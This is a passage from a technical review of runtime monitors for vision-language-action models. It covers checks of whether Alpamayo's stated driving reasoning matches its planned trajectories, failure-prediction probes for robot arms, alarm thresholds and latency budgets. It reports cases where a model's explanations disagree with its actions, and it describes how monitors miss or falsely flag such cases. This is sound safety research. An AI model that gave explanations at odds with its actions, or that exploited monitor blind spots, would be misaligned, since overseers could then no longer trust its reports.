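| Rule-based | none | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Ego-frame | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Ego-frame | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Ego-frame | Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Ego-frame | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 |
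| Lane-aware | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

The best version, the lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5, raised 25 alarms, of which 21 were correct. Its precision is 21 ÷ 25 = 0.84, its recall is 21 ÷ 26 = 0.81, and

F1 = 2 × 0.84 × 0.81 ÷ (0.84 + 0.81) = 0.82

Lane information improved the results with every judge, mostly by reducing false alarms. The small Qwen model with lane information outperformed Opus 5.5 with raw positions, so the choice of evidence mattered more here than the strength of the judge. Some of the gain may come from the prompt, because Yu and colleagues also adapted the scoring instructions and examples to the lane information. The judges that write text are too slow to check every plan.

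Some of the remaining errors came from overly literal readings. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still creeping at a few centimetres per second, and a "nudge" because the car moved three metres sideways, although it never left its lane. Other errors came from missing evidence. Checking a sentence about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead requires the gap between the two vehicles, but the judge receives only the car's own motion. In one pair, the car's speed rose from 9.26 to 10.21 metres per second. Qwen3.5-4B treated this as closing the gap and raised an alarm, while the annotators found the pair consistent. This is a serious limitation for Alpamayo because following the vehicle ahead is the most common speed decision in the benchmark.

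Yu and colleagues recommend a strict alarm threshold when an alarm triggers a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and a loose one when it only saves the plan for later review. With Opus 5.5 and lane information, a strict threshold that raised alarms only at a score of 1 caught 27% of mismatches, and 88% of its alarms were right. A loose threshold that raised them at 3 or below caught 96%, and 60% of its alarms were right.

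Fixed rules like those in the weakest monitor can also distort research findings. Mayumu and colleagues reported that Alpamayo 1 did not carry out 37.9% of its stated stops, but they counted a stop only if the car's speed was below 0.5 metres per second at the end of the path. A car braking correctly for a red light more than 6.4 seconds away would fail this test. Under their rules, every stated nudge and every decision to keep the lane matched the path, whereas Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side no more often than chance. The teams tested different versions of the model, but a gap this wide probably has more to do with how they measured agreement.

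### Do mismatches warn of danger?

The annotators also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard, regardless of the sentence. For the 100 pairs with reliable sentences, the results were:

| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Path does not match the sentence | 7 | 19 |
| Path matches the sentence | 2 | 72 |

About 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatches with every judge. The other two unsafe paths did what their sentences described, so even a perfect consistency monitor would miss them. Nine unsafe paths are too few for a precise detection rate, but the difference in unsafe rates is large enough to suggest a real link between mismatch and unsafe motion.

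The best version also raised 18 false alarms on the 91 safe paths, so only 7 of its 25 alarms concerned an unsafe plan. A better judge would not solve this problem, because in 14 of the 18 cases the path did differ from the sentence, but harmlessly. A monitor that agreed with the annotators on every pair would have raised 19 false alarms, one more than Opus 5.5. To reduce false alarms, the system would also need to check whether a mismatch is dangerous.

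Unreliable sentences are a bigger gap. Of the 17 unsafe paths across all 150 pairs, eight came with the 50 unreliable sentences, a rate of 16% compared with 9% for the reliable ones. Yu and colleagues left these 50 pairs out of the monitors' tests because a comparison with a bad specification is hard to interpret. The seven unsafe mismatches are therefore only 41% of all the unsafe paths in the benchmark. A monitor in a car would also receive the unreliable sentences, which the researchers removed using human labels. They list an automatic filter as future work.

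Yu and colleagues also ran two safety monitors that do not use the stated reasoning. SelfOracle learns to reproduce ordinary camera images and raises an alarm when its reproduction is poor. One version caught three of the nine unsafe paths and the other caught none. A distance monitor, which raises an alarm if any other road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds, caught four and raised 33 false alarms. Both monitors did worse than the lane-aware monitor, but Yu and colleagues describe them as simple reference points, and AlpaSim does not supply the traffic-light states and physical boundaries that stronger monitors use. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reading the stated reasoning is better than a good external check.

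Because there were so few unsafe paths, Yu and colleagues searched another 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and kept 15 pairs with a reliable sentence and an unsafe path. Ten of the 15 paths did not match their sentences, a share similar to the seven of nine in the main set. Depending on the judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10 of the 15 pairs and the ego-frame monitor flagged 7 to 9, so lane information no longer gave a clear advantage. The annotators also found these scenes harder. A second annotator agreed on whether the sentence was reliable in 13 of 19 candidate pairs, compared with 9 of 10 in a check on the main benchmark.

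### Waiting for a second alarm

A single mismatched plan may do no harm if the next one corrects it. The stated reasoning can also be unstable. Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1 repeatedly on each of 100 clips, changing only the random numbers, and its explanation changed in 88 of them. Nguyen and colleagues observed Alpamayo switching between left and right turns in consecutive traces. A monitor could ignore brief mismatches by raising an alarm only when several plans in a row fail.

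Yu and colleagues tested this with the lane-aware monitor and Qwen3.5-4B, on 92 pairs for which they also had the four preceding plans. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report:

| Alarm when the monitor flags | Mismatches caught (of 25) | False alarms (of 67) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current plan | 22 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Two plans in a row | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
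| Three plans in a row | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Any two of the last three | 19 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Any three of the last five | 17 | 19 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Requiring a second flag removes 14 of the 16 false alarms and loses 7 of the 22 correct ones. F1 hardly changes, but the two monitors would behave very differently in a car. If an alarm makes the car brake hard, requiring two flags is much more tolerable. It delays the alarm by only one planning step if the judge can keep up with the planner. Requiring a third flag loses four more correct alarms without removing either of the two remaining false ones.

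The voting rules do worse partly because of how Yu and colleagues scored them. A vote can raise an alarm because of earlier plans even if the monitor accepts the current one, but the annotators labelled only the current plan. If an earlier mismatch was real and the model has since corrected it, the alarm counts as false. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the seven mismatches dropped by the two-in-a-row rule were brief and harmless or whether the judge missed a lasting one. Yu and colleagues used only recorded pairs, so they have no evidence on whether acting on these alarms would make driving safer.

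### Choosing a motion that fits the text

Instead of raising an alarm, a system can generate several motions and carry out one that matches the text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, developed such a method, called SEAL, for a simulated robot arm. The arm's VLA writes a list of steps, what it has done so far, and the next step, such as picking up the soup. SEAL then works as follows:

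1. The VLA generates ten candidate action sequences for the next step. They differ because the model samples its actions at random.
2. A simulator runs each candidate to its end and produces images of the result.
3. GPT-4o receives the image from the start of the task, the images of the result and the text of the step, and outputs whether the candidate achieved the step.
4. The arm carries out the first candidate that passes.

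This method avoids much of the difficulty that lanes cause in driving because it compares the text with a picture of the outcome rather than a list of coordinates. If the text is about soup but the picture shows the gripper holding cream cheese, the candidate fails.

Wu and colleagues compared SEAL with the same VLA without the check, with 50 trials for each task. These are the success rates after training on their largest dataset:

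| Tasks | No check | SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Instructions reworded | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or swapped | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |

SEAL can only choose among the motions that the VLA generates. If each candidate independently had a one in five chance of achieving a step, at least one of ten would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but generating more candidates does not help if none of them can work. The results for individual tasks fit this pattern. The success rate for putting the cream cheese and the tomato sauce in the basket rose from 30% to 82%, but the rate for the milk and the butter rose only from 0% to 4%. With the smallest training dataset, SEAL did not help with new combinations (16%, against 18% without it).

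These gains are a best case because Wu and colleagues tested the arm in the same simulator that predicted the outcomes. After a candidate passed, they set the simulator to that candidate's final state, so the prediction was always right, and failed candidates had no consequences. A real arm would need a learned model or a digital copy of its surroundings, and either would have errors. GPT-4o also made mistakes, mainly about whether the gripper was touching an object and about partly hidden objects.

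SEAL also relies on the text being right. That was reasonable for the arm, whose written plans were correct in every familiar task after training on the smallest dataset, so most failures came from the movements. Alpamayo's sentences were unreliable in a third of DriveAlignBench. A driving system that sampled ten trajectories and chose one that matched "nudge left to overtake" would reject the paths that stayed in lane and pick one that moved towards the oncoming car. With the same sentence, a consistency monitor would make the milder mistake of raising an alarm about a path that stayed safely in lane.

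## Do internal signals warn of failure?

SEAL and the consistency monitors need written reasoning to compare with the motion. Many VLAs produce none, and in DeepThinkVLA the text had almost no influence on the gripper. A monitor can instead use the model's internal activations or the sequence of movements it proposes. The model computes both before the arm moves, so reading them adds little time, but they are harder to interpret than text. Anyone can see that a sentence about cream cheese is wrong when the instruction was about soup, but no one can interpret a list of 2,048 activations without first matching it with past successes and failures.

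### Training a probe on past failures

A probe is a small network that takes a larger network's activations as input. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a robot arm would fail its task. They started from a pattern in the last-layer activations of π0-FAST, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks for a simulated arm, activations from failing runs fell in one region of a plot, whatever the task. In one run, the activations stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot. Much of the pattern came from a single kind of failure, in which the planned movements became unstable and the arm left the camera's view. On a real arm with more varied tasks, the same kind of plot showed no clear separation between failing and successful runs.

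The simpler of their two probes gives each time step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values so far:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here eₜ is the list of activations at step t, g is the small network, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The other probe is an LSTM, a network that keeps information from earlier steps, and outputs a single score between 0 and 1. Both probes need only one label for each run in the training data, success or failure, and every step of a failed run counts as a failure.

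A running total rises even when all is well, so the alarm threshold has to change over time. Gu and colleagues set it with functional conformal prediction, which extends KnowNo's method from single scores to whole curves:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h(t)

μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at that moment. The width h(t) is just large enough that at most a chosen share of new successful runs, say 10%, will cross the threshold at any time. As before, the calibration runs must resemble the new ones, and the guarantee covers false alarms only. A probe that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

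Gu and colleagues measured how well the scores separate failures from successes using the ROC-AUC, which is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50. Averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, the simpler probe reached 78 on tasks it had not trained on. The best alternative, which compares activations with stored examples, reached 74. Measures based on the probabilities of the action tokens reached at most 62 on the two models that have such tokens. On a real arm with 13 tasks, no method exceeded 64 on unseen tasks, so the probe was only modestly better than guessing. In two failed real runs shown in the paper, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

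### A score crosses its threshold

Suppose an arm has to put a mug on a shelf, and the mug slips from its grip after 6.5 seconds. These illustrative figures show the scores of that run and of another run that succeeds:

| Time (s) | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Score, failing run | Score, successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
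| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Successful runs have an average score of 0.10 while the arm approaches the mug and 0.20 once it starts to grasp, so both thresholds rise at 4 seconds. The higher threshold adds a width of 0.20 to the average before that point and 0.30 after it, and the lower threshold adds half as much. The higher threshold triggers an alarm at 6 seconds, half a second before the mug slips. The lower one triggers it at 4 seconds, leaving 2.5 seconds to stop or correct the grasp. But the lower threshold also causes a false alarm in the successful run, when the arm hesitates over the mug at 5 seconds and the score reaches 0.37.

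A threshold that varies with time works best when every run follows roughly the same schedule. If one drawer takes twice as long to open as another, the robot will be at different stages of the task four seconds into each run. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant threshold for this reason.

### When did the failure begin?

SAFE's training labels mark the first few seconds of a failed run as failure, even though nothing may have gone wrong until the mug slipped at 6.5 seconds. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that this blurs the difference between normal and failing behaviour. Marking the start of every failure by hand would solve the problem but take a lot of work, so they have people do it for only a few runs.

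FailureSpot first trains a probe on rough labels that software computes from the robot's movements. A VLA of this kind usually plans a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, carries out the first few and then plans again. The rough label is higher when successive chunks disagree and when the movements are large. The system then finds the runs on which this probe is least certain. For a predicted failure probability *p*, the uncertainty at one step is

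H = −p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

The probe's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.69 when its predicted probability p is 0.5 and 0.20 when p is 0.95. People mark where failure begins in the roughly 15% of training runs with the highest average uncertainty, and the probe is retrained on those runs.

On π0, another Physical Intelligence model, a probe trained only on the rough labels ranked steps backwards. Its ROC-AUC for single steps on unseen tasks was 30.7, well below the 50 expected from guessing. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces consistent plans and therefore low rough labels. Further training on the marked runs raised the score to 90.5, while a similar probe trained only on marked runs reached 61.8. A backwards ranking still contains information, and the human labels presumably reversed its direction. The method did much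 worse on OpenVLA, which plans one movement at a time and so has no overlapping chunks. The two FailureSpot probes scored 50.3 and 56.1 on that model for whole runs on unseen tasks.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to locate the start of a failure without anyone marking it. Their training compares pairs of runs. The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin *m*, and the penalty for falling short is

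max(0, m − peak of failed run + peak of successful run)

With a margin of 0.5, the penalty is 0.3 if the failed run's score peaks at 0.6 and the successful run's at 0.4. If the peaks are 0.9 and 0.2, there is no penalty. The successful run's peak might come from an awkward pause that the robot recovered from, so the probe has to learn to distinguish a pause from a real mistake. A further penalty applies within each failed run. The software treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and requires the average score after it to exceed the average before it. This could reinforce a wrong guess, since the starting point comes from the probe's own scores, but Park and colleagues report that it lies close to where annotators put it. They also report balanced accuracy up to 11.7% higher than the strongest earlier probe.

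Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, take the opposite approach to Ma and colleagues. They train their probe, VLA-TuG, on the steps before the failure, label all of those steps as failure, and leave out everything afterwards. They argue that later steps teach the probe to recognise a run that has already failed, when its job is to recognise one that is about to fail. In 218 tasks from a larger simulated benchmark, LIBERO-X, other ways of labelling reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average, and labelling the steps after the mistake as failures did worst.

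The two teams disagree less than this suggests, because they score probes differently. Ma and colleagues score a probe on whether it classifies each moment correctly, including the moments after the mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues give credit only for alarms at or before the mistake, so a probe that detects a dropped mug perfectly, but only after the drop, scores nothing. Such a probe could still help a robot that can pick the mug up again, but a robot carrying hot soup needs a warning before it spills.

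### Error bounds on unfamiliar tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues also provide measurements of the trade-off in the mug example. They set VLA-TuG's threshold for several target rates of false alarms, using successful runs of familiar tasks, and then tried it on new runs of those tasks and on tasks the probe had never met. A failure counts as caught in time if the alarm comes no later than the mistake:

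| Target for false alarms | Familiar tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: caught in time | Unseen tasks: false alarms | Unseen tasks: caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 16% | 35% |
| 15% | 14% | 65% | 26% | 51% |
| 20% | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| 25% | 25% | 80% | 49% | 72% |
| 30% | 29% | 83% | 57% | 77% |

The average false-alarm rate is close to the target on familiar tasks but roughly one and a half to two times the target on unseen ones, as expected when a conformal threshold is used under distribution shift. SAFE's false alarms on unseen tasks also exceeded the chosen limit, on three of five benchmarks.

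VLA-TuG sets its own threshold with a stricter procedure, Learn-then-Test, which limits missed detections as well as false alarms. The user chooses a maximum rate of false alarms, α, and a minimum share of failures caught in time, β. For each of 181 candidate thresholds, the software counts false alarms and failures not caught in time on 158 to 209 calibration runs. It then calculates the probability of getting counts at least this good if the threshold actually violated one of the targets, and accepts the threshold only if that probability is very low. With 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both targets on runs like those used for calibration. If the software accepts none, it provides no threshold and no guarantee.

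According to the paper's abstract, these bounds stay valid on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. A "run" here means a full round of training and testing with a particular set of tasks held out, and there were 14. The baselines are other ways of setting a threshold, not other probes. The detailed results make the contrast less striking:

| Targets: false alarms / caught in time | Rounds with an accepted threshold | False-alarm target met on unseen tasks | Early-detection target met on unseen tasks |
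|---|---|---|---|
| at most 15% / at least 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| at most 20% / at least 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| at most 30% / at least 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| at most 40% / at least 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The 86% figure is six of seven rounds. It excludes another seven rounds in which the procedure found no acceptable threshold, and it covers only the false-alarm target. The 21% figure is for the simplest conformal threshold, which met targets of 15% or more in at most three of 14 rounds. SAFE's time-varying threshold reached four of 14, or 29%. With a stricter false-alarm limit of 10%, the simplest threshold met the limit in seven of 14 rounds, while Learn-then-Test found no acceptable threshold in any round.

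The targets in the first row are also very weak. A device that raised an alarm at the start of a random 15% of runs would meet both. Meeting the 30% and 45% targets requires doing better than chance, but a monitor that just met them would miss more than half of failures and interrupt nearly a third of good runs. If one run in 100 failed, as few as 1.5% of its alarms might be correct.

Much of the improvement comes from raising fewer alarms overall. At the 15% target on unseen tasks, the accepted thresholds gave 10% false alarms and caught 27% of failures in time, while the simple threshold gave 26% false alarms and caught 51%. Using the simple threshold with a lower target could give a similar result. The advantage of Learn-then-Test is that it refuses when the calibration data cannot support the user's request, so an operator can learn that the probe isn't good enough before deployment rather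 than from the robot's mistakes.

### Unfamiliar activations and plans that disagree

All these probes need examples of failure, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. VLA-FAIL, the detector from Seligmann and colleagues, works without failure examples by combining two signals: how unusual the model's activations are compared with those on its training data, and how inconsistent its successive plans are with each other.

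For the activations, the detector uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

*f* is the current list of last-layer activations, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. With a single activation, D² is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a value of 3.5 gives D² = 9. With many activations, Σ also makes it possible to detect an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

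The models in these tests generate motion by refining random numbers, so their activations would vary even if the scene stayed the same. VLA-FAIL therefore uses the same random numbers each time it reads the activations. It calculates a distance for each future movement in the chunk and uses the largest.

The other signal comes from the overlap between chunks. If a model plans 50 movements and carries out ten before planning again, the last 40 movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first 40 of the new one. For each direction of motion, the disagreement is

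average gap between old and new positions ÷ distance the new plan covers during the overlap

Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres, and the new plan puts it at 13, 15 and 17. The average gap is 3 centimetres and the new plan covers 4, so the disagreement is 3 divided by 4, or 0.75. If the new plan instead moved the arm quickly from 13 to 43 centimetres, the same gap would give only 0.1. Dividing by the distance covered matters because a 3-centimetre change would ruin a careful insertion but hardly affect a long reach.

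A robot may have good reason to change its plan once, so VLA-FAIL looks for persistent disagreement by smoothing the values:

S(new) = 0.9·S(old) + 0.1·disagreement

If S starts at zero and disagreement stays at 0.75, S takes five plans to reach 0.31. Smoothing makes the signal steadier but delays it. The distance needs no smoothing and usually gives an earlier, less accurate warning. The system raises an alarm when either signal reaches its threshold.

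Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each. Their accuracy measure is precision averaged over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The combined detector scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with X-VLA, and between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5, a successor to π0. They conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks, but the averages don't clearly support this. Over the six tasks, the disagreement signal alone averaged about 0.94 with X-VLA, the same as the combination, and 0.83 with π0.5, compared with 0.77 for the combination. An alarm that either signal can trigger also has the false alarms of both. In simulation, however, the combination detected X-VLA's failures earlier than the disagreement signal did.

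The distance tends to work better when a robot keeps retrying the same action, and the disagreement signal when its movements become jerky. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that neither is likely to catch a model that confidently does the wrong thing, such as stopping early or ignoring part of the instruction. The signals may therefore miss many failures. In Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X runs, 37% of failures involved the wrong object, and an arm can move smoothly while reaching for the wrong object. When they tested two older detectors based on movement consistency, both did much worse than VLA-TuG on those tasks.

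### How early the alarms come, and what they cost

| Study | Tested on | Evidence on timing | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 18 simulated tasks, 13 on a real arm | Average alarm time compared with annotated failure times | Under 1 ms |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | 228 simulated tasks, 8 on a real arm | Share of failures with an alarm at or before the mistake | 0.12 ms |
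| Seligmann and colleagues | 6 tasks on a real arm, one large simulated benchmark | Share of the run that has passed at the alarm | 1 to 3 ms |
| Ma and colleagues | 10 simulated tasks | Average alarm before the average start of failure, at the best threshold | One small network |
| Park and colleagues | Two simulated benchmarks and a real arm | Alarms close to the annotated start of failure | Over 2,000 times faster than a vision-language monitor |

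These timing measures can't be converted into one another, and a system can score well on any of them while giving very little warning. In Podolinsky and colleagues' measure, an alarm at the moment of the mistake counts as early. An average alarm time can also look early if a few very early alarms offset many late ones.

The computation required is easier to judge. VLA-TuG takes 0.12 milliseconds, while one run of the VLA it monitors takes 54, and the arm spends 400 milliseconds carrying out each set of movements. Methods that draw several plans at each step need more computation. Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 about one and a half times slower and π0-FAST more than twice as slow. Storing examples can also require a lot of memory and time. One detector that compares each step with every training step needed about 3 gigabytes of memory and took 369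 milliseconds per step without a graphics processor.

Sentinel, an earlier monitor, uses a vision-language model to catch failures that do not show up in internal signals. According to Seligmann and colleagues, Sentinel compares the spread of possible movements in successive plans and also has a vision-language model answer questions about video of the robot at work. Such a model could notice that the gripper is holding the wrong object or that nothing has moved for a while. Ma and colleagues object that such a monitor can generally detect a mistake only once it is visible. It is also slow and not always more accurate than a probe. Park and colleagues' probe was 13.1% more accurate than the vision-language monitor they compared it with. The two approaches could work together, with a fast probe at every step and a video check every few seconds.

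### Does the probe detect failure or recognise the task?

Activations contain information about the instruction and the scene, so if a robot nearly always fails at stacking blocks and nearly always succeeds at closing drawers, a probe can score well by detecting blocks. VLA-TuG's training could make this more likely, because it labels even the first step of a failed run as a failure, when the task may be the only thing that distinguishes that run from a successful one.

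Researchers usually test a probe on tasks that were not used to train it. Podolinsky and colleagues held out progressively more, up to a whole skill such as pushing buttons. Their score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms at the start of runs would score 20.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | Unseen skills |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to past successes and failures | 71.2 | 15.9 |
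| SAFE (LSTM) | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 |

The distance measure did best on familiar tasks but worse than random alarms on unseen skills, so it probably relied heavily on what the familiar tasks look like. VLA-TuG kept much more of its accuracy, which is good evidence that it detects something general about failing. But its drop from 67.8 to 39.0 suggests that a good part of its performance on familiar tasks was specific to those tasks. On unseen tasks with a real arm, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE scored 25.1, not far above random alarms. Moving the annotated failure times one second later put SAFE ahead.

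The number of training tasks may also matter. Gu and colleagues trained their simpler probe on seven of the LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other three, where it scored 73 on OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on three tasks and tested it on seven, where it scored 55. The two tests differed in other ways, but a probe trained on only three tasks has little chance to learn what failures have in common across tasks.

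In simulation, a probe can also take a shortcut by using run length. LIBERO ends a run when the robot succeeds and otherwise lets it continue to a time limit, so failed runs are always the longest. A probe that only counted seconds would perfectly separate failures from successes. Gu and colleagues prevented this by scoring every run of a task at the time the shortest one ended. In their real-robot test, all runs of a task had the same length, and each task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so knowing the task gave no advantage either. No method exceeded 64 on unseen tasks in that test.

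### Failed tasks and dangerous ones

These studies train and test their detectors on whether the robot completed its task, not on whether it did harm. An arm may still count as successful if it knocks over a glass on its way to the mug, while freezing harmlessly in mid-air counts as a failure. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests with the real arm, 57% of failures were failed grasps and 12% were cases of getting stuck. Only 9% involved knocking over, pushing away or dropping an object, so a detector could miss all of those and still catch 91% of failures.

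Podolinsky and colleagues also predict the kind of failure, so that the robot can stop for a dangerous one and retry after a missed grasp. VLA-TuG chooses among ten kinds, which they merged into seven for the LIBERO-X test because some were rare. On unseen tasks, its first choice was right 20% to 26% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The right answer was among its top three 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing. On the real arm, its first choice was hardly better than a guess (22% against 20%). These predictions are too unreliable for deciding which alarms the robot can ignore. A more direct solution would be to label harmful events in the training runs, whether or not the task succeeded, and train a separate probe on them. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on their detector alone for safety, especially around people.

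All of these tests used a robot arm handling objects, usually on a table. Gu and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether a probe would still work on a different kind of robot, or on a real robot if the probe was trained in simulation. Driving poses a further problem because probes need examples of failure to train on, and nobody can collect hundreds of real crashes.

VLA-FAIL's disagreement signal would be the easiest to transfer to driving, because at full rate nearly all of each Alpamayo plan overlaps with the next. But a sudden change of plan is the right response when a pedestrian steps into the road, and the signal would have to distinguish this from confusion. For a robot arm, smoothing separates the two, but it adds a delay. With the same setting and ten plans a second, the signal would take 0.7 seconds to reach half its final level, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly ten metres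 in that time.

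## Can monitoring finish before the machine must act?

The 0.7 seconds that smoothing would cost a car is short compared with the time some monitors need for a single verdict. How long a monitor can take depends on what else has to happen after a hazard appears. A camera has to record the scene, the planner has to produce a plan, the monitor has to judge it, and the machine has to switch to its fallback and carry it out. A car that brakes to a stop needs a distance of

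d = v·(t_sense + t_plan + t_monitor + t_switch) + v² ÷ (2b)

Here *v* is the speed, *b* is the braking deceleration, and each *t* is the time that one stage takes. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared travels 16.1 metres before it stops. If sensing, planning and switching take a tenth of a second each, they add 4.2 metres, so the car needs about 20 metres even if the monitor takes no time. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the monitor must finish within 0.7 seconds for the car to stop in time.

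### Verdicts in milliseconds or half a minute

Yu and colleagues timed their consistency monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable sentences. The last three rows show the lane-aware monitor with different judges. The distances are for 50 km/h and the median time, and the final column adds the other stages from the example above:

| Monitor | Median time | 95% of verdicts within | Distance during verdict | Total distance to stop |
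|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 2.1 ms | 2.5 ms | 3 cm | 20 m |
| Jev 1.14 (probabilities only) | 0.10 s | 0.16 s | 1.4 m | 22 m |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (reasons first) | 3.75 s | 12.3 s | 52 m | 72 m |
| Qwen3.5-4B (reasons first) | 30.5 s | 45.6 s | 424 m | 444 m |

The rules were the fastest monitor but the least accurate. Most of the judges' delay comes from the text they generate before the verdict. DeepSeek generated 691 tokens on average and Qwen 4,757, so the small Qwen model took about eight times as long as the much larger DeepSeek. Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, is missing from the table because Yu and colleagues ran it through a batch service that doesn't report times for single queries.

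Alpamayo's trajectories cover 6.4 seconds, so a verdict that takes 30.5 seconds arrives 24 seconds after the plan has ended. DeepSeek's verdict would arrive with 2.65 seconds of the plan left, but the planner would have replaced that plan dozens of times by then. Adding computers would not shorten the delay. One copy of the DeepSeek judge can check about one plan in 38, so 38 copies could check every plan, but the car would still travel 52 metres before each verdict arrived. Waiting for two alarms in a row removed most of Qwen's false alarms on recorded plans, but in a moving car it would take a single Qwen judge about a minute.

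Yu and colleagues suggest that a monitor may not need to check every plan, because successive plans overlap. The car would then need fewer verdicts, but each one would take just as long. Jev is the only judge they timed that finishes within the 0.7 seconds. Its time includes the network trip to a remote server, but not finding the right lane on the map or preparing the prompt. A car would need either a connection that never drops or a similar judge that runs on board.

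### The car's own computer

Planning took a tenth of a second on a powerful graphics processor, and the largest Alpamayo model needs hardware of that class. According to DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving*, that model used 72,115 mebibytes of memory in a test, most of the capacity of an 80-gigabyte data-centre processor.

In November 2026, NVIDIA presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model small enough to run in a car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a trajectory on the company's DRIVE AGX Thor car computer. This vendor figure comes from the post's summary, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated and tells readers to verify. If it is right, a car moving at 50 km/h covers 2.2 to 2.6 metres while the model plans, about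 a metre more than in the example above. The computer would also produce only five or six plans a second, unless it starts each plan before finishing the last.

Alpamayo 2 Edge writes reasoning only when needed, to save computation. A monitor that compares the written reasoning with the trajectory would therefore have nothing to compare for many routine plans. Planning would presumably also take longest in unusual scenes, where the car may have the least time to spare.

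The monitor must share the car's computer with the planner and the perception software. NVIDIA (2025) rates Thor at 1,000 trillion operations per second, about four times the 254 trillion of its predecessor, Orin. Much of the research on slow reasoning in moving robots has used a version of Orin made for robots, so newer hardware should reduce the delays. But even a fourfold gain in speed would only cut DeepSeek's time from 3.75 seconds to almost one second, which is still longer than the car in the example has.

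### Keeping fallbacks open while a model reasons

A slow verdict can still be useful if the machine avoids closing off its options while it waits. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system for this, called AESOP, and tested it mainly on drones. It works in four steps:

1. Before the flight, a small language model turns descriptions of normal scenes into embeddings. These are lists of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. The system stores them as a record of past experience.
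2. During the flight, an object detector describes what the camera shows, and the small model turns this description into an embedding too. The system raises an alarm if even the most similar stored scene is not similar enough.
3. The alarm starts a larger language model, which receives the description and a list of fallbacks, such as two alternative landing sites. It reasons in writing and then outputs either "continue" or one of the fallbacks.
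4. Until that answer arrives, the controller flies the drone so that every fallback on the list stays within reach.

The second step measures similarity by the angle between two embeddings. With *e* as the embedding of the current scene and eᵢ as a stored one, the anomaly score is

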